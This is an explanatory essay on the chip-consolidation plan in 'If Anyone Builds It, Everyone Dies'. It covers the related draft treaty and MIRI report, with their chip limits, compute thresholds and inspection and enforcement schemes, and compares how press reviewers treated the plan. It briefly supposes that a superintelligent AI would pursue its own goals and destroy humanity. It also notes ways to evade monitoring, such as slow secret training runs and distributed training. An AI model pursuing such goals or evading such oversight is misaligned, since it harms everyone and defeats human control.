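# How reviewers reacted to the AI chip plan in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

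## What the book proposes for AI chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky is a co-founder and Soares the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Their book is about superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks. Companies make today's AI models with an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces the right outputs. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who work this way cannot choose the goals a model ends up with, and that a superintelligent model would therefore pursue its own goals and destroy humanity in the process, without malice. They conclude that the whole world has to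 stop trying to build one. Roughly the last third of the book is about how to do that. Its central proposal is that governments should gather powerful AI chips in places that several countries can monitor, and that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Readers can believe the warning and still think the chip plan hopeless, or support some kind of ban but want it enforced differently.

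### Why the plan depends on hardware

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and most of the powerful ones are in data centres. Chips are usually compared with the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that cost about $30,000 in 2025. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. An H100 can do about 990 trillion FLOP a second at a precision common in AI work. Training a model near the frontier in 2025 took more than 1e24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

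In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI improves through better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms. They argue that chips are a good place for a regulator to intervene because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates most of the advanced ones, and it depends on a lithography machine that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a country with advanced industry would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

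Chips are also hard to hide in the quantities needed to train a powerful model. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that training one of the most powerful models of 2025 took more than 100,000 chips running for months. Each chip draws about as much electricity as an average American home, so a large data centre uses as much as a small city. It needs transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can see. The book considers whether a government could put a data centre inside a mountain, using the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, the American military bunker in Colorado. The bunker's diesel generators could probably power around 10,000 of the most advanced chips. Running those chips continuously would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take twenty.

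The authors expect few side effects for ordinary computer users, since an H100 needs data-centre cooling and is typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than a standard consumer processor. This comparison slightly favours the plan because it uses the central processor (CPU) of a normal computer, and the graphics cards in expensive gaming machines come much closer to the H100's speed.

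Algorithms are harder to control than chips because they aren't physical objects, and a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. In an answer on the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the era in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever". Even under a ban on new models, people could study the existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works, and invent methods efficient enough to escape monitoring. The plan therefore includes a ban on research as well as controls on chips.

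### The plan in the final chapters

The book presents its policy only after 12 chapters and a few pages of the next, according to a reader's review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The policy passages are short, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes them at length in *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a national ban would not protect the nation that passed it, because a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. Their first step is therefore international chip consolidation, which means moving all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs to places where observers from several treaty powers can watch it. Inspectors cannot monitor chips they cannot find, and a few large known sites are much easier to inspect than thousands of small ones.

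The plan needs a cut-off because some collections of chips are too small to be worth monitoring. The book says nobody knows how to calculate the number at which a collection becomes fatal, and it suggests setting the limit low, "say, at the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024". Keeping nine in a garage without international monitoring would be illegal. The word "say" shows that eight is an example. The offence is keeping the chips unmonitored, so an owner of nine or nine thousand could in principle keep them by letting observers in.

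Yudkowsky and Soares defend the low limit in the book by comparing the choice to walking near a cliff edge. Humanity might survive going closer, but it has no good reason to find out. In the website answer on chip ownership, they argue that if the limit is too low, a few people make slower progress on interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, everyone dies. They concede there that "something would be lost" and say that proposing the rule brings them no joy. They also put the price of nine H100s at $270,000 or more, so the image of a garage is slightly misleading, since hardly any hobbyist has that much hardware. The eight-chip limit is more likely to affect university departments and small companies first, because H100s commonly come in servers of eight and a second server would put the owner over.

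This limit is more than a thousand times lower than the number of chips used in the work it is meant to prevent. Clara Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that frontier training runs in 2025 used tens of thousands of chips, though she is otherwise critical of the plan. Whether such a wide margin is prudent or excessive depends mostly on how much one thinks better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

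The book's next step is to make it illegal to continue publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. It argues that humanity probably cannot survive if such publication remains legal, and it presents the ban, like the chip limit, as a reluctant request.

The book explains enforcement with a hypothetical case in which the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia take the danger seriously, but another nuclear power does not and starts building a data centre to push AI further. The treaty powers should first tell that country that the data centre frightens them, ask it not to build, and offer it membership of the treaty on equal terms, with its chips monitored like everyone else's. If it goes ahead, they must make clear that they will destroy the site "by cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", and they must be ready to do so even if the country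 threatens to respond with nuclear weapons. The book's reason is that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons, and it openly accepts the risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these measures would make little difference to most people's daily lives. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the American libertarian magazine, quotes their further claim that the plan "wouldn't make much of a difference with regard to state power". Mowshowitz notes that the printed book does not discuss whether the monitoring is technically possible. He thinks it is, for whatever hardware governments choose to monitor, but he has no ready answer for consumer GPUs and decentralised attempts over the long run.

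### The draft treaty on the website

A reviewer who read only the printed book had little more than this to go on, because the rest is online. Some early reviewers did consult the online material. Reason's reviewer cites the website's material on the nature of intelligence and calls the online resources "more coherent than the book", but does not mention the draft treaty. The treaty, published by If Anyone Builds It as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has fifteen articles, most of them with commentary. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. They describe the treaty as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

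The draft treaty applies to any "covered chip cluster", which means a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The drafters acknowledge in a note that this limit is twice the book's, but they consider it probably safe for some time yet. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because the limit is measured in H100-equivalents, it allows fewer chips if they are newer and faster. A single GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-GPU rack system, exceeds it, as do three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips and are within the limit.

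Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over any network. An owner could not avoid the rule by putting 30 chips in four houses and connecting them over the internet. Smaller sets may stay where they are without monitoring, as long as nobody combines them, moves them between sites to avoid inspectors, or uses them for forbidden training.

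Governments would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find every covered cluster on their territory and move it into facilities that they declare to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). By the same deadline, they would give the agency a register of the chips, listing locations, quantities and any serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction, so a country could not hide chips by declaring them broken.

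All member states would have a vote in the agency's general conference. A 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, would approve surprise inspections. At declared sites, the agency could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and heat. It could also rerun a job to check whether the operator had declared it truthfully. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The agency would track new chips from factory to data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Countries outside the treaty could expect to be refused if they tried to buy chips.

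Gathering the chips does not by itself stop anyone from training a more powerful model on them, and the drafters want people to keep using existing AI such as ChatGPT. So the draft treaty also has limits on what the chips may do, which are absent from the eight-chip passage in the book:

- Developers could carry out training runs below 1e22 FLOP without telling the agency.
- Governments would have to report runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP in advance, along with the training code. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead.
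- Governments would ban runs above 1e24 FLOP, apart from exceptions that the council could grant for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.
- For further training of a model that already existed, the ban would start lower, at 1e23 FLOP.

The draft treaty also restricts research more broadly than the passage Mowshowitz quotes, which is concerned with publication. Governments would control or prohibit the research itself, including work on better training methods, the design of more efficient AI chips, and distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on chips in several places linked by a network. Restricting distributed training research would directly protect the chip limit, since good distributed training would make small, scattered sets of chips useful.

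The draft treaty's provisions on force are more procedural than the book's and in one respect broader. The treaty authorises "Protective Actions", from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort. Outside emergencies, a state would first have to try other means such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, state publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. The council would review each action afterwards, but a state would not need its permission to begin. States could take such action against members as well as non-members. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.

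### The November 2025 report

Two months after the book came out, MIRI's technical governance team posted a longer proposal, which the September reviewers could not have read. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the 120 days and the FLOP thresholds, but replaces the ISIA with a coalition led by the United States and China. Their governments would at first be the only members of the executive council, and each could veto any decision of the technical body below it. The team reasons that these two countries lead in AI, that no agreement works without both, and that together they could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join.

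The draft treaty lets a medium-sized training run proceed after 30 days without a response. Scher and colleagues would instead require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and would let developers use only techniques on an official whitelist. The whitelist would also help inspectors detect forbidden research, because an unfamiliar technique in training code would be evidence that someone had been working on new techniques.

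The team would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so it uses computing power instead. The ban at 1e24 FLOP is below the 3e24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, so it would rule out training at a scale developers had already reached. The team says models at the 1e22 level had so far looked harmless, and a run of that size would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident.

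Under the consolidation plan in the November 2025 report, large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, provided that monitors had access. Most of the chips that had to be moved would come from smaller clusters. The team suggests that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Consolidation might be temporary. If engineers developed secure monitoring devices inside the chips, inspectors might be able to check them without gathering them. The team thinks developing these devices would take two to five years. Until then, it sees no feasible alternative to consolidation except destroying the world's stock of chips.

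Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice some of the benefits of better AI and the United States' technological lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They expect the halt might have to last decades. They also say the political will for it does not exist, since as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. But they argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement in stages, much as past arms control did.

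Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would have been enough if governments had adopted it when the report came out, but that later changes in AI could weaken it. Algorithms are improving, and developers had begun to get more out of models by spending computing power while the model answers a question, as OpenAI did with its o-series. A cap on training does not limit that. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write on the website that stopping AI "gets harder every month" and that their outline assumes an early halt. A country could also break the agreement suddenly. If it still had its chips, even under inspection, it could seize them and quickly start a forbidden training run, whereas a country whose chips and factories were gone might need ten years to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still let the chips survive so that people can go on using existing AI and governments have less reason to refuse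 the agreement, but they acknowledge that they may not have struck the best balance.

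## What newspaper and magazine reviewers said about the chip plan

Most press reviewers gave the chip plan a sentence or two, or left it out. They focused mainly on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and those who discussed the remedy were more likely to mention bombing data centres than monitoring chips.

The eighteen reviews compared below come from general newspapers and magazines and from a few publications that specialise in science, policy or AI. Nearly all appeared between late August and early December 2025. The comparison leaves out trade notices, interviews and personal blogs. It also leaves out Reason and Asterisk, whose reviews matter more for their particular objections. Collier's review in Asterisk names the eight-chip limit, so omitting it slightly understates how often the press mentioned the limit.

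The counts come from eight of the eighteen reviews. The other ten are included only for their verdicts on the book, as quoted by other writers, because quoted passages can't show that a reviewer never mentioned chips.

### Verdicts on the book

Several reviewers rejected the book outright. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors are earnest but "just wrong" and have no evidence-based case. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the book very readable but its argument "fatally flawed", and said he would rather people worked on problems such as climate change. Watkins (2025) treated Yudkowsky's fear of AI as a fear of death in the New Statesman essay *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, much of which is about Yudkowsky's life and fan fiction. Ball (2025) called the book a blend of third-rate science fiction, weak technical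 analysis and terrible geopolitics in *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator.

Some of the hostile reviews were careless. Steven Adler, cited in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a roundup by Mowshowitz, who supports the book, points out that The New York Times wrongly said the book never defines "superintelligence" or "intelligence". The definitions are on pages 4 and 20. Mowshowitz complains that Aron never explains the book's supposed fatal flaw, apart from disputing what it means for a machine to want something.

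Other reviewers were persuaded or nearly persuaded. David Shariatmadari wrote in The Guardian that anyone who cares about the future should read the book's arguments. Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Kevin Canfield recommended it in the San Francisco Chronicle. Paul Wood accepted the book's warning in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, which ran in The Spectator's World edition less than three weeks before Ball's attack appeared in the British edition.

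The largest group was worried but had doubts. Ian Leslie of The Observer enjoyed the book without believing that superintelligence is imminent or would probably kill everyone. Steven Levy wrote in Wired that his gut told him the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but that he couldn't be sure. Grace Byron of The Washington Post thought the book felt like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed it for The Times Literary Supplement (TLS), and his advice to readers of his newsletter was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss", as Marcus put it in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*

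Kraus (2025) judges the book's thesis unproven in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for the legal and security publication Lawfare. He writes that nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity, or how the world will change before one exists. But he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* for Arc, can't say with confidence whether the book is right, and worries more that powerful AI will faithfully serve a few executives, investors and generals. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day* for the New Zealand magazine The Listener, gives several reasons to doubt the danger, then asks how many chances the reader wants to take with the species.

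Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of the book and thinks no company should be allowed to build superintelligence. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, agrees that developers must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe.

| Reviewer | Verdict on the book | What they wrote about chips | Argument or label |
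|---|---|---|---|
| Hashim, Transformer | Agrees with the warning, dislikes the writing | The eight-chip limit | Label ("draconian"), plus a complaint about thin explanation |
| Konstantinou, Arc | Undecided, takes the danger seriously | Control of advanced chips in general | Argues against it |
| McLauchlan, The Listener | Undecided, uneasy | Closing large GPU clusters and banning chips | Argues briefly that it won't happen |
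| Kraus, Lawfare | Unproven | Monitoring most high-performance chips | Neither |
| Piper, The Argument | Half persuaded | Nothing on chip limits, one line on data centres | Doubts that the world would agree to a ban |
| Ball, The Spectator | Rejects it | Nothing | Argues against military enforcement |
| Wood, The Spectator, World edition | Accepts the warning | Nothing on chip limits | Neither |
| Watkins, New Statesman | Rejects it | Nothing | Neither |
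| Marche, The New York Times | Rejects it | Not counted | Not counted |
| Becker, The Atlantic | Rejects it | Not counted | Not counted |
| Aron, New Scientist | Rejects it | Not counted | Not counted |
| Levy, Wired | Sceptical, not certain | Not counted | Finds the remedies in general improbable |
| Byron, The Washington Post | Critical | Not counted | Finds the instructions in general vague |
| Marcus, TLS | Flawed but worth heeding | Not counted | Not counted |
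| Leslie, The Observer | Enjoyable, unconvincing | Not counted | Not counted |
| Shariatmadari, The Guardian | Favourable | Not counted | Not counted |
| Whipple, The Times | Favourable | Not counted | Not counted |
| Canfield, San Francisco Chronicle | Favourable | Not counted | Not counted |

Among the eight reviewers in the counts:

- Six mentioned military strikes, although Watkins did so only to say that the book had dropped the idea of nuclear ones.
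- Four mentioned controls on chips.
- One, Hashim, gave the eight-chip limit.

None of the newspaper and magazine reviewers mentioned the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips, even though Kraus and Piper both consulted the book's website. Only Konstantinou and McLauchlan argued against controlling chips. Ball and Piper objected to other parts of the book's proposed remedy.

### Objections to controlling chips

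Hashim describes the limit correctly and calls the book's remedies "draconian", but he doesn't say they are wrong. He reasons that it may be sensible to shut everything down now if the next training run could be fatal. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares spend too little time explaining why policymakers should choose these measures and why other proposals would fall short.

A commenter replied under the review that nobody can address everything in 233 pages and that the online resources go into far more detail. The resources do give far more detail on how the treaty would work. But its drafters call their numbers best guesses, so a reader who wanted to know why the limit should be eight or sixteen chips rather than a thousand would still find little beyond the general case for caution.

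Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, made the fullest argument. He thinks the plan treats advanced chips like enriched uranium, as something scarce and hard to make that the great powers could agree to control. But developers keep getting more out of less computing power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which he takes as proof that vastly more efficient algorithms are possible. The AI that kills everyone might therefore run in a small data centre that is hard to monitor.

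Konstantinou then discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that some inventions could put mass destruction within reach of many people. Bostrom thinks controlling such inventions might take constant surveillance of the whole world, which in many cases would have to start before anyone had invented them. Konstantinou argues that someone nearly certain of extinction could use this reasoning to justify almost any surveillance state. He isn't against stopping AI, and he thinks people worried about jobs, the environment and extinction might campaign together. But they would have to decide how seriously to take the extinction argument, because that determines how far enforcement could go.

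Konstantinou doesn't discuss the low chip limit or the ban on publishing research, which together might keep small clusters harmless for longer than he allows. But the research ban also partly supports his point about surveillance, because checking what every researcher is working on is harder than counting the chips in a building.

McLauchlan concludes that nobody will write off the shareholder value tied to AI, even with the future of the species at stake. The seven largest American technology companies have all invested heavily in AI, and Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, sells the chips. His political point is reasonable, but he describes the plan loosely, since it would let owners keep their chips if they accepted monitoring. Investors would still have a lot to lose, because a halt to more powerful models would presumably reduce demand for new chips.

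Kraus mentions the chips in half a sentence, in a passage on how governments might respond to public alarm. He reports that the book calls for a treaty under which most high-performance AI chips would be monitored, and adds that less drastic measures could also be valuable, particularly if superintelligence proves fairly easy to control. Elsewhere he mentions better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap language models that would watch more powerful systems for signs of malice. Companies could do all of this while training ever more capable models, which the chip plan is meant to prevent. These measures are therefore an alternative to the plan only for readers who share his doubts about how dangerous those models would be.

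### Objections to the remedies in general

Some of the sharpest remarks were about the remedies as a whole. Levy, who also doubted the extinction scenario, wrote in Wired that the book's proposals for preventing disaster were more improbable than "the idea that software will murder us all". His criticism is about how far-fetched the proposals are, but even a politically hopeless proposal can work if governments adopt it.

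Byron called the book a polemic with vague instructions, not a manual. That is fair to much of the printed text, which leaves deadlines and inspection procedures to the website, but less fair to the chip limit, for which the book suggests a number. The journalist Matthew Yglesias recommended the book in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, but said, without giving reasons, that he didn't find the authors "that persuasive in terms of solutions".

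In The Argument, Piper describes the plan as a worldwide ban, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, with every data centre accounted for. She doesn't expect the world to give up the wealth AI researchers promise unless someone first proves that superintelligence is possible, close and impossible to control. Waiting for that proof would be too dangerous if a laboratory could stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she considers the claim that this could happen the weakest part of the book's argument.

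Piper wants the United States to ban companies from building superintelligence and to work with other countries so that nobody else builds it. She doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance. Elsewhere in the review, she notes that the United States can't even stop the sale of its own chips to China. She uses this to argue that people wouldn't follow a clever plan for containing a superintelligence, but it is also a problem for any treaty that depends on knowing where the chips are.

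Marcus looked to different technology for a solution. According to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Marcus agrees that governments should be more concerned and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. Marcus ends his TLS review by wishing the book had explored other ways of building AI, including alternatives to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Mowshowitz replies that the present race would probably have to stop first. His long account of the review includes nothing from Marcus on chips.

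Whipple reviewed the book favourably in The Times but wrote that he saw no way to avoid the outcome it predicts. This suggests that he didn't expect governments to carry out its proposals.

### Air strikes and a ban on all AI

Ball gives the most distorted account of the plan. He writes that the authors want nuclear powers to track all AI research and attack any country that engages in it. In the book's example, the treaty powers destroy one dangerous data centre, and only after diplomacy has failed.

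The correction does not answer Ball's main objection. He thinks the policy could easily start a nuclear war, and he doubts that the superpowers would trust one another to keep their commitments. He suggests that China would object if the United States attacked North Korea over AI. The book accepts some risk of nuclear war. But Ball leaves out the part of the plan that would monitor chips, which would let rival governments check on each other without relying on trust.

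Watkins makes the opposite mistake. He says the authors have softened Yudkowsky's opinions for a mass audience, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". This is literally true, because the strikes in the book are conventional, but New Statesman readers would not learn from his review that the book proposes bombing data centres.

Konstantinou and McLauchlan both connect the book with an earlier opinion article in which Yudkowsky defended air strikes on rogue data centres. The article appeared in Time, as Konstantinou says, but McLauchlan credits it to The New York Times. Wood reports the proposed treaty and describes bombing as a last resort. Hashim lists the chip limit, the research ban and the threat of force as separate measures, and he thinks the authors chose the most shocking way to describe them. He suggests they could have pointed out that every international agreement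 implicitly depends on military force.

Reviewers also exaggerated how much AI work the plan would forbid. Kraus first describes the proposal as "suspending all efforts to make machines think", although he later says, correctly, that it covers only work that could lead to superintelligence.

### Did the verdict on the book decide the treatment of the plan?

In the eight reviews, the attention given to the plan is only loosely related to the reviewer's view of the book. A reviewer who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to study a treaty against it, and one who is convinced may be too busy passing on the warning. Watkins and Wood fit this pattern. Watkins rejects the book and ignores the plan, while Wood accepts the warning and reports the treaty without examining it. But Ball, who also rejects the book, gives a whole paragraph to enforcement, and Reason's hostile reviewer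 quotes the authors on what the plan would mean for state power. Hashim and Piper both criticise the remedy while agreeing with much of the warning. Konstantinou, who hadn't made up his mind, discusses chips in the most detail.

The book's structure may explain reviewers' silence about chips at least as well, since the policy comes late and takes up little space. Piper, who found the second half stronger than the opening, wondered in a footnote "who actually finishes a book" in 2025. The air strikes were also already familiar, because Yudkowsky had argued for them publicly since 2023.

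## The case made by supporters of a halt

Few people who praised the book also praised its chip plan. Most endorsed the warning, or some kind of ban, and said nothing about hardware. The fullest case for controlling chips comes from Yudkowsky and Soares and the colleagues who helped them write the material on the book's website.

### Why start with chips

A developer needs chips, algorithms and skilled people to build a more powerful AI, and chips are the easiest for a government to count. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI algorithms. They admit the number could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Once someone publishes a better algorithm, anyone can copy it, which isn't true of a chip factory.

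Inspectors would have to watch only a few companies, according to the drafters' notes to Article VI of the draft treaty, which covers chip production. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. It makes most AI chips with versions of a single manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need.

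Chips that owners have already installed are harder to track. In their notes to *Article V*, on consolidation, the drafters say intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. To find smaller sites, governments would check sales records, interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and require owners to report their chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on law and social pressure to slow progress in algorithms. They point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, which led biologists to stop some genetic experiments voluntarily, and to an American programme of the 1990s that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. They don't expect a research ban to stop everyone, but they think governments would be much less likely to cheat if leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them and their families. They acknowledge that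 a government would have an incentive to cheat if it saw superintelligence as a strategic asset.

Supporters of a halt also want governments to start tracking chips internationally before leaders are convinced of the danger. Otherwise there may be too many untracked chips by the time those leaders change their minds. Someone who rejects the rest of the plan could accept this part, since tracking chips doesn't commit anyone to a halt.

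### The argument from unequal costs

The argument for the eight-chip limit, given in the website's answer on chip ownership, is that a limit set too low only hampers a few people, while one set too high could kill everyone. A supporter can accept this without believing that nine chips are likely to destroy the world. Suppose that leaving clusters of between nine and a thousand chips unmonitored raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, even without counting future generations, and the inconvenience to the owners of those clusters looks small in comparison.

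But the same calculation would favour a limit of one chip, or none. The drafters stop at 16 partly for practical reasons. In the notes to *Article V*, they say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult and that still lower limits would be increasingly infeasible. A low limit is therefore harder to enforce, which the answer about hampered hobbyists leaves out. The drafters also have a technical reason. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 1e24 FLOP, the point at which the treaty would ban a training run, so an owner could secretly break the rule with permitted hardware, but only very slowly.

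The claim that a low limit imposes little burden holds up well for individuals. The drafters note that nobody would reach the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. Some of Nvidia's desktop AI cards are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips and would probably count towards the limit, but an owner would still need more than 16 of them to exceed it.

### What it would cost AI companies

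The companies that run today's large AI services have more chips than any limit under discussion, so it makes no difference to them whether the limit is eight or a thousand. Their costs would come from monitoring and from the rules on how they could use monitored chips.

The monitoring looks tolerable. Like the November 2025 report, *Article V* would leave large data centres with their owners, who could keep running old models. A company that had to move a small cluster could still use its machines remotely. The drafters don't think this would be very burdensome, because many companies already rent computing power in the cloud. Many data centres now mix AI chips with other chips. The drafters would like owners to separate them, but would give this up if it proved too inconvenient.

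A company could therefore keep running its chatbot but could not train a much better one, because the cap on training is below the scale that developers had already reached in 2025. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty would also restrict research into making models more efficient to deploy or use. Engineers who thought they could serve the same customers with half as many chips might need the agency's oversight to pursue the idea, or might be forbidden to pursue it. Investors who had paid for the next generation of models would lose much of the return they hoped for. Under the treaty, factories could keep making chips under supervision, so a company could presumably still add capacity for its existing models.

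In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, guesses that registering and inspecting chip factories, buyers and data centres would raise chip prices by a few percent and turn an industry with average regulation into one of the most heavily regulated. He is defending Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 for a deal between the United States and China. Unlike MIRI's plan, it would let companies keep building more capable AI under a gradually rising ceiling, so his estimate covers the cost of tracking chips but not the cost of a halt.

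Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think the book's policies would wreck the global economy, if governments could carry them out at all. The chip limit alone seems unlikely to do this, because it would leave existing services running. It is more plausible that the limits on training and research would, given how much money companies have committed to better models. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a low limit would hamper only a few people, they are describing the effect of choosing eight chips over a higher number, not the effect of the whole plan.

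### What the book's admirers endorsed

Wood's review in The Spectator's World edition accepts the book's warning. He interviewed Soares and quotes two sceptical professors. He concludes that people should err on the side of caution if there is "even the slimmest chance" of AI destroying all life on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their chip limit with much the same reasoning, but Wood doesn't apply it to chips. The only AI chips he mentions are the 200,000 that run Sable, the fictional AI in the book's extinction story. His praise is for raising the alarm. He reports the proposed treaty, and his closing hope that people will end the "suicide race" suggests some sympathy for a ban.

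Michael Noetel, an associate professor at the University of Queensland, reviewed the book for The Conversation alongside *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. His review, *If we don't control the AI industry* (2025), covers the chip plan in one sentence, where he writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want to go further than California's new AI safety law and treat chips like uranium, tracking them the way people track an iPhone and limiting how many anyone can have.

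The iPhone comparison is slightly misleading, because the draft treaty relies on registers and inspectors, since today's chips lack secure ways to report on themselves. Noetel is a sympathetic reviewer, but he only describes the chip plan and doesn't say whether he supports it. He endorses regulation in general, calling for rules that stop the worst harms while keeping the benefits, and for better research on how likely AI is to go rogue. He discloses that he is a director of Effective Altruism Australia and has received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk.

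Mowshowitz comes closest to defending the limit. He admits that he first thought it insane, since nobody seems likely to destroy the world with nine GPUs, but adds, "But now we'd be talking price." He means that anyone who agrees that some number of unmonitored chips is too many has accepted the principle of a limit and disagrees only about the number. This is a good answer to readers who find any limit absurd, though it gives no reason to prefer a limit of eight to one of eight hundred.

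Mowshowitz doesn't adopt the plan himself. He is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that there is no other way, and he thinks a pause by one country alone would not help. He now wants governments to build the ability to agree and enforce a treaty, in case they need one, and to learn enough about AI to know when they do. A register of chips would fit this well. He supports the warning and preparing a ban, and he would be willing to discuss the chip limit.

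The endorsements that Yudkowsky and Soares collected on the book's website follow the same pattern. Thirteen people praise the book there, and none mentions chips. They include the economist Ben Bernanke, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and the actor Mark Ruffalo. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, calls on governments to take collective action. The geneticist George Church praises the remedy in general terms, saying the book shows how to prevent superhuman AI from killing everyone.

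Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, is more specific and more sceptical. He doubts that AI will lead to extinction, but he thinks the book's proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserve serious consideration. Endorsements are short and meant to sell books, so it means little that the other twelve don't mention chips.

Some readers recommended the book for its warning despite its policy proposals. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the first two parts the best available introduction to the risk for a general audience. It calls the last part, which contains the policy proposals, "pretty bad" and suggests skipping it. When the book came out, Collier noticed that people who worry about AI were tempted to embrace it because anything that draws attention to the danger seems useful.

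### Campaigners for a pause

PauseAI, an international campaign group, organised eight public readings of the book in Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia in September and October 2025. On its page about the events, the group invites people to support an international treaty that would pause frontier AI development, but it doesn't mention chips. PauseAI's account of its strategy, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, may help explain why. The group sees its job as building a public movement that makes strong government action more likely, and it can use the book's warning for that without taking a position on how many GPUs a private individual may keep.

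Andrea Miotti, the founder of another campaign group, ControlAI, helped to draft an older hardware proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power. It limits what developers do with chips, whereas the eight-chip limit restricts who may hold them without inspection. A cap on use is less intrusive for owners, but inspectors can't easily enforce it without knowing where the chips are.

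Supporters of a halt also disagree about how long it should last. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter from March 2023, asked for at least six months. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a post supporting a later public statement, says nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying is very low. Yudkowsky and Soares think that could take decades.

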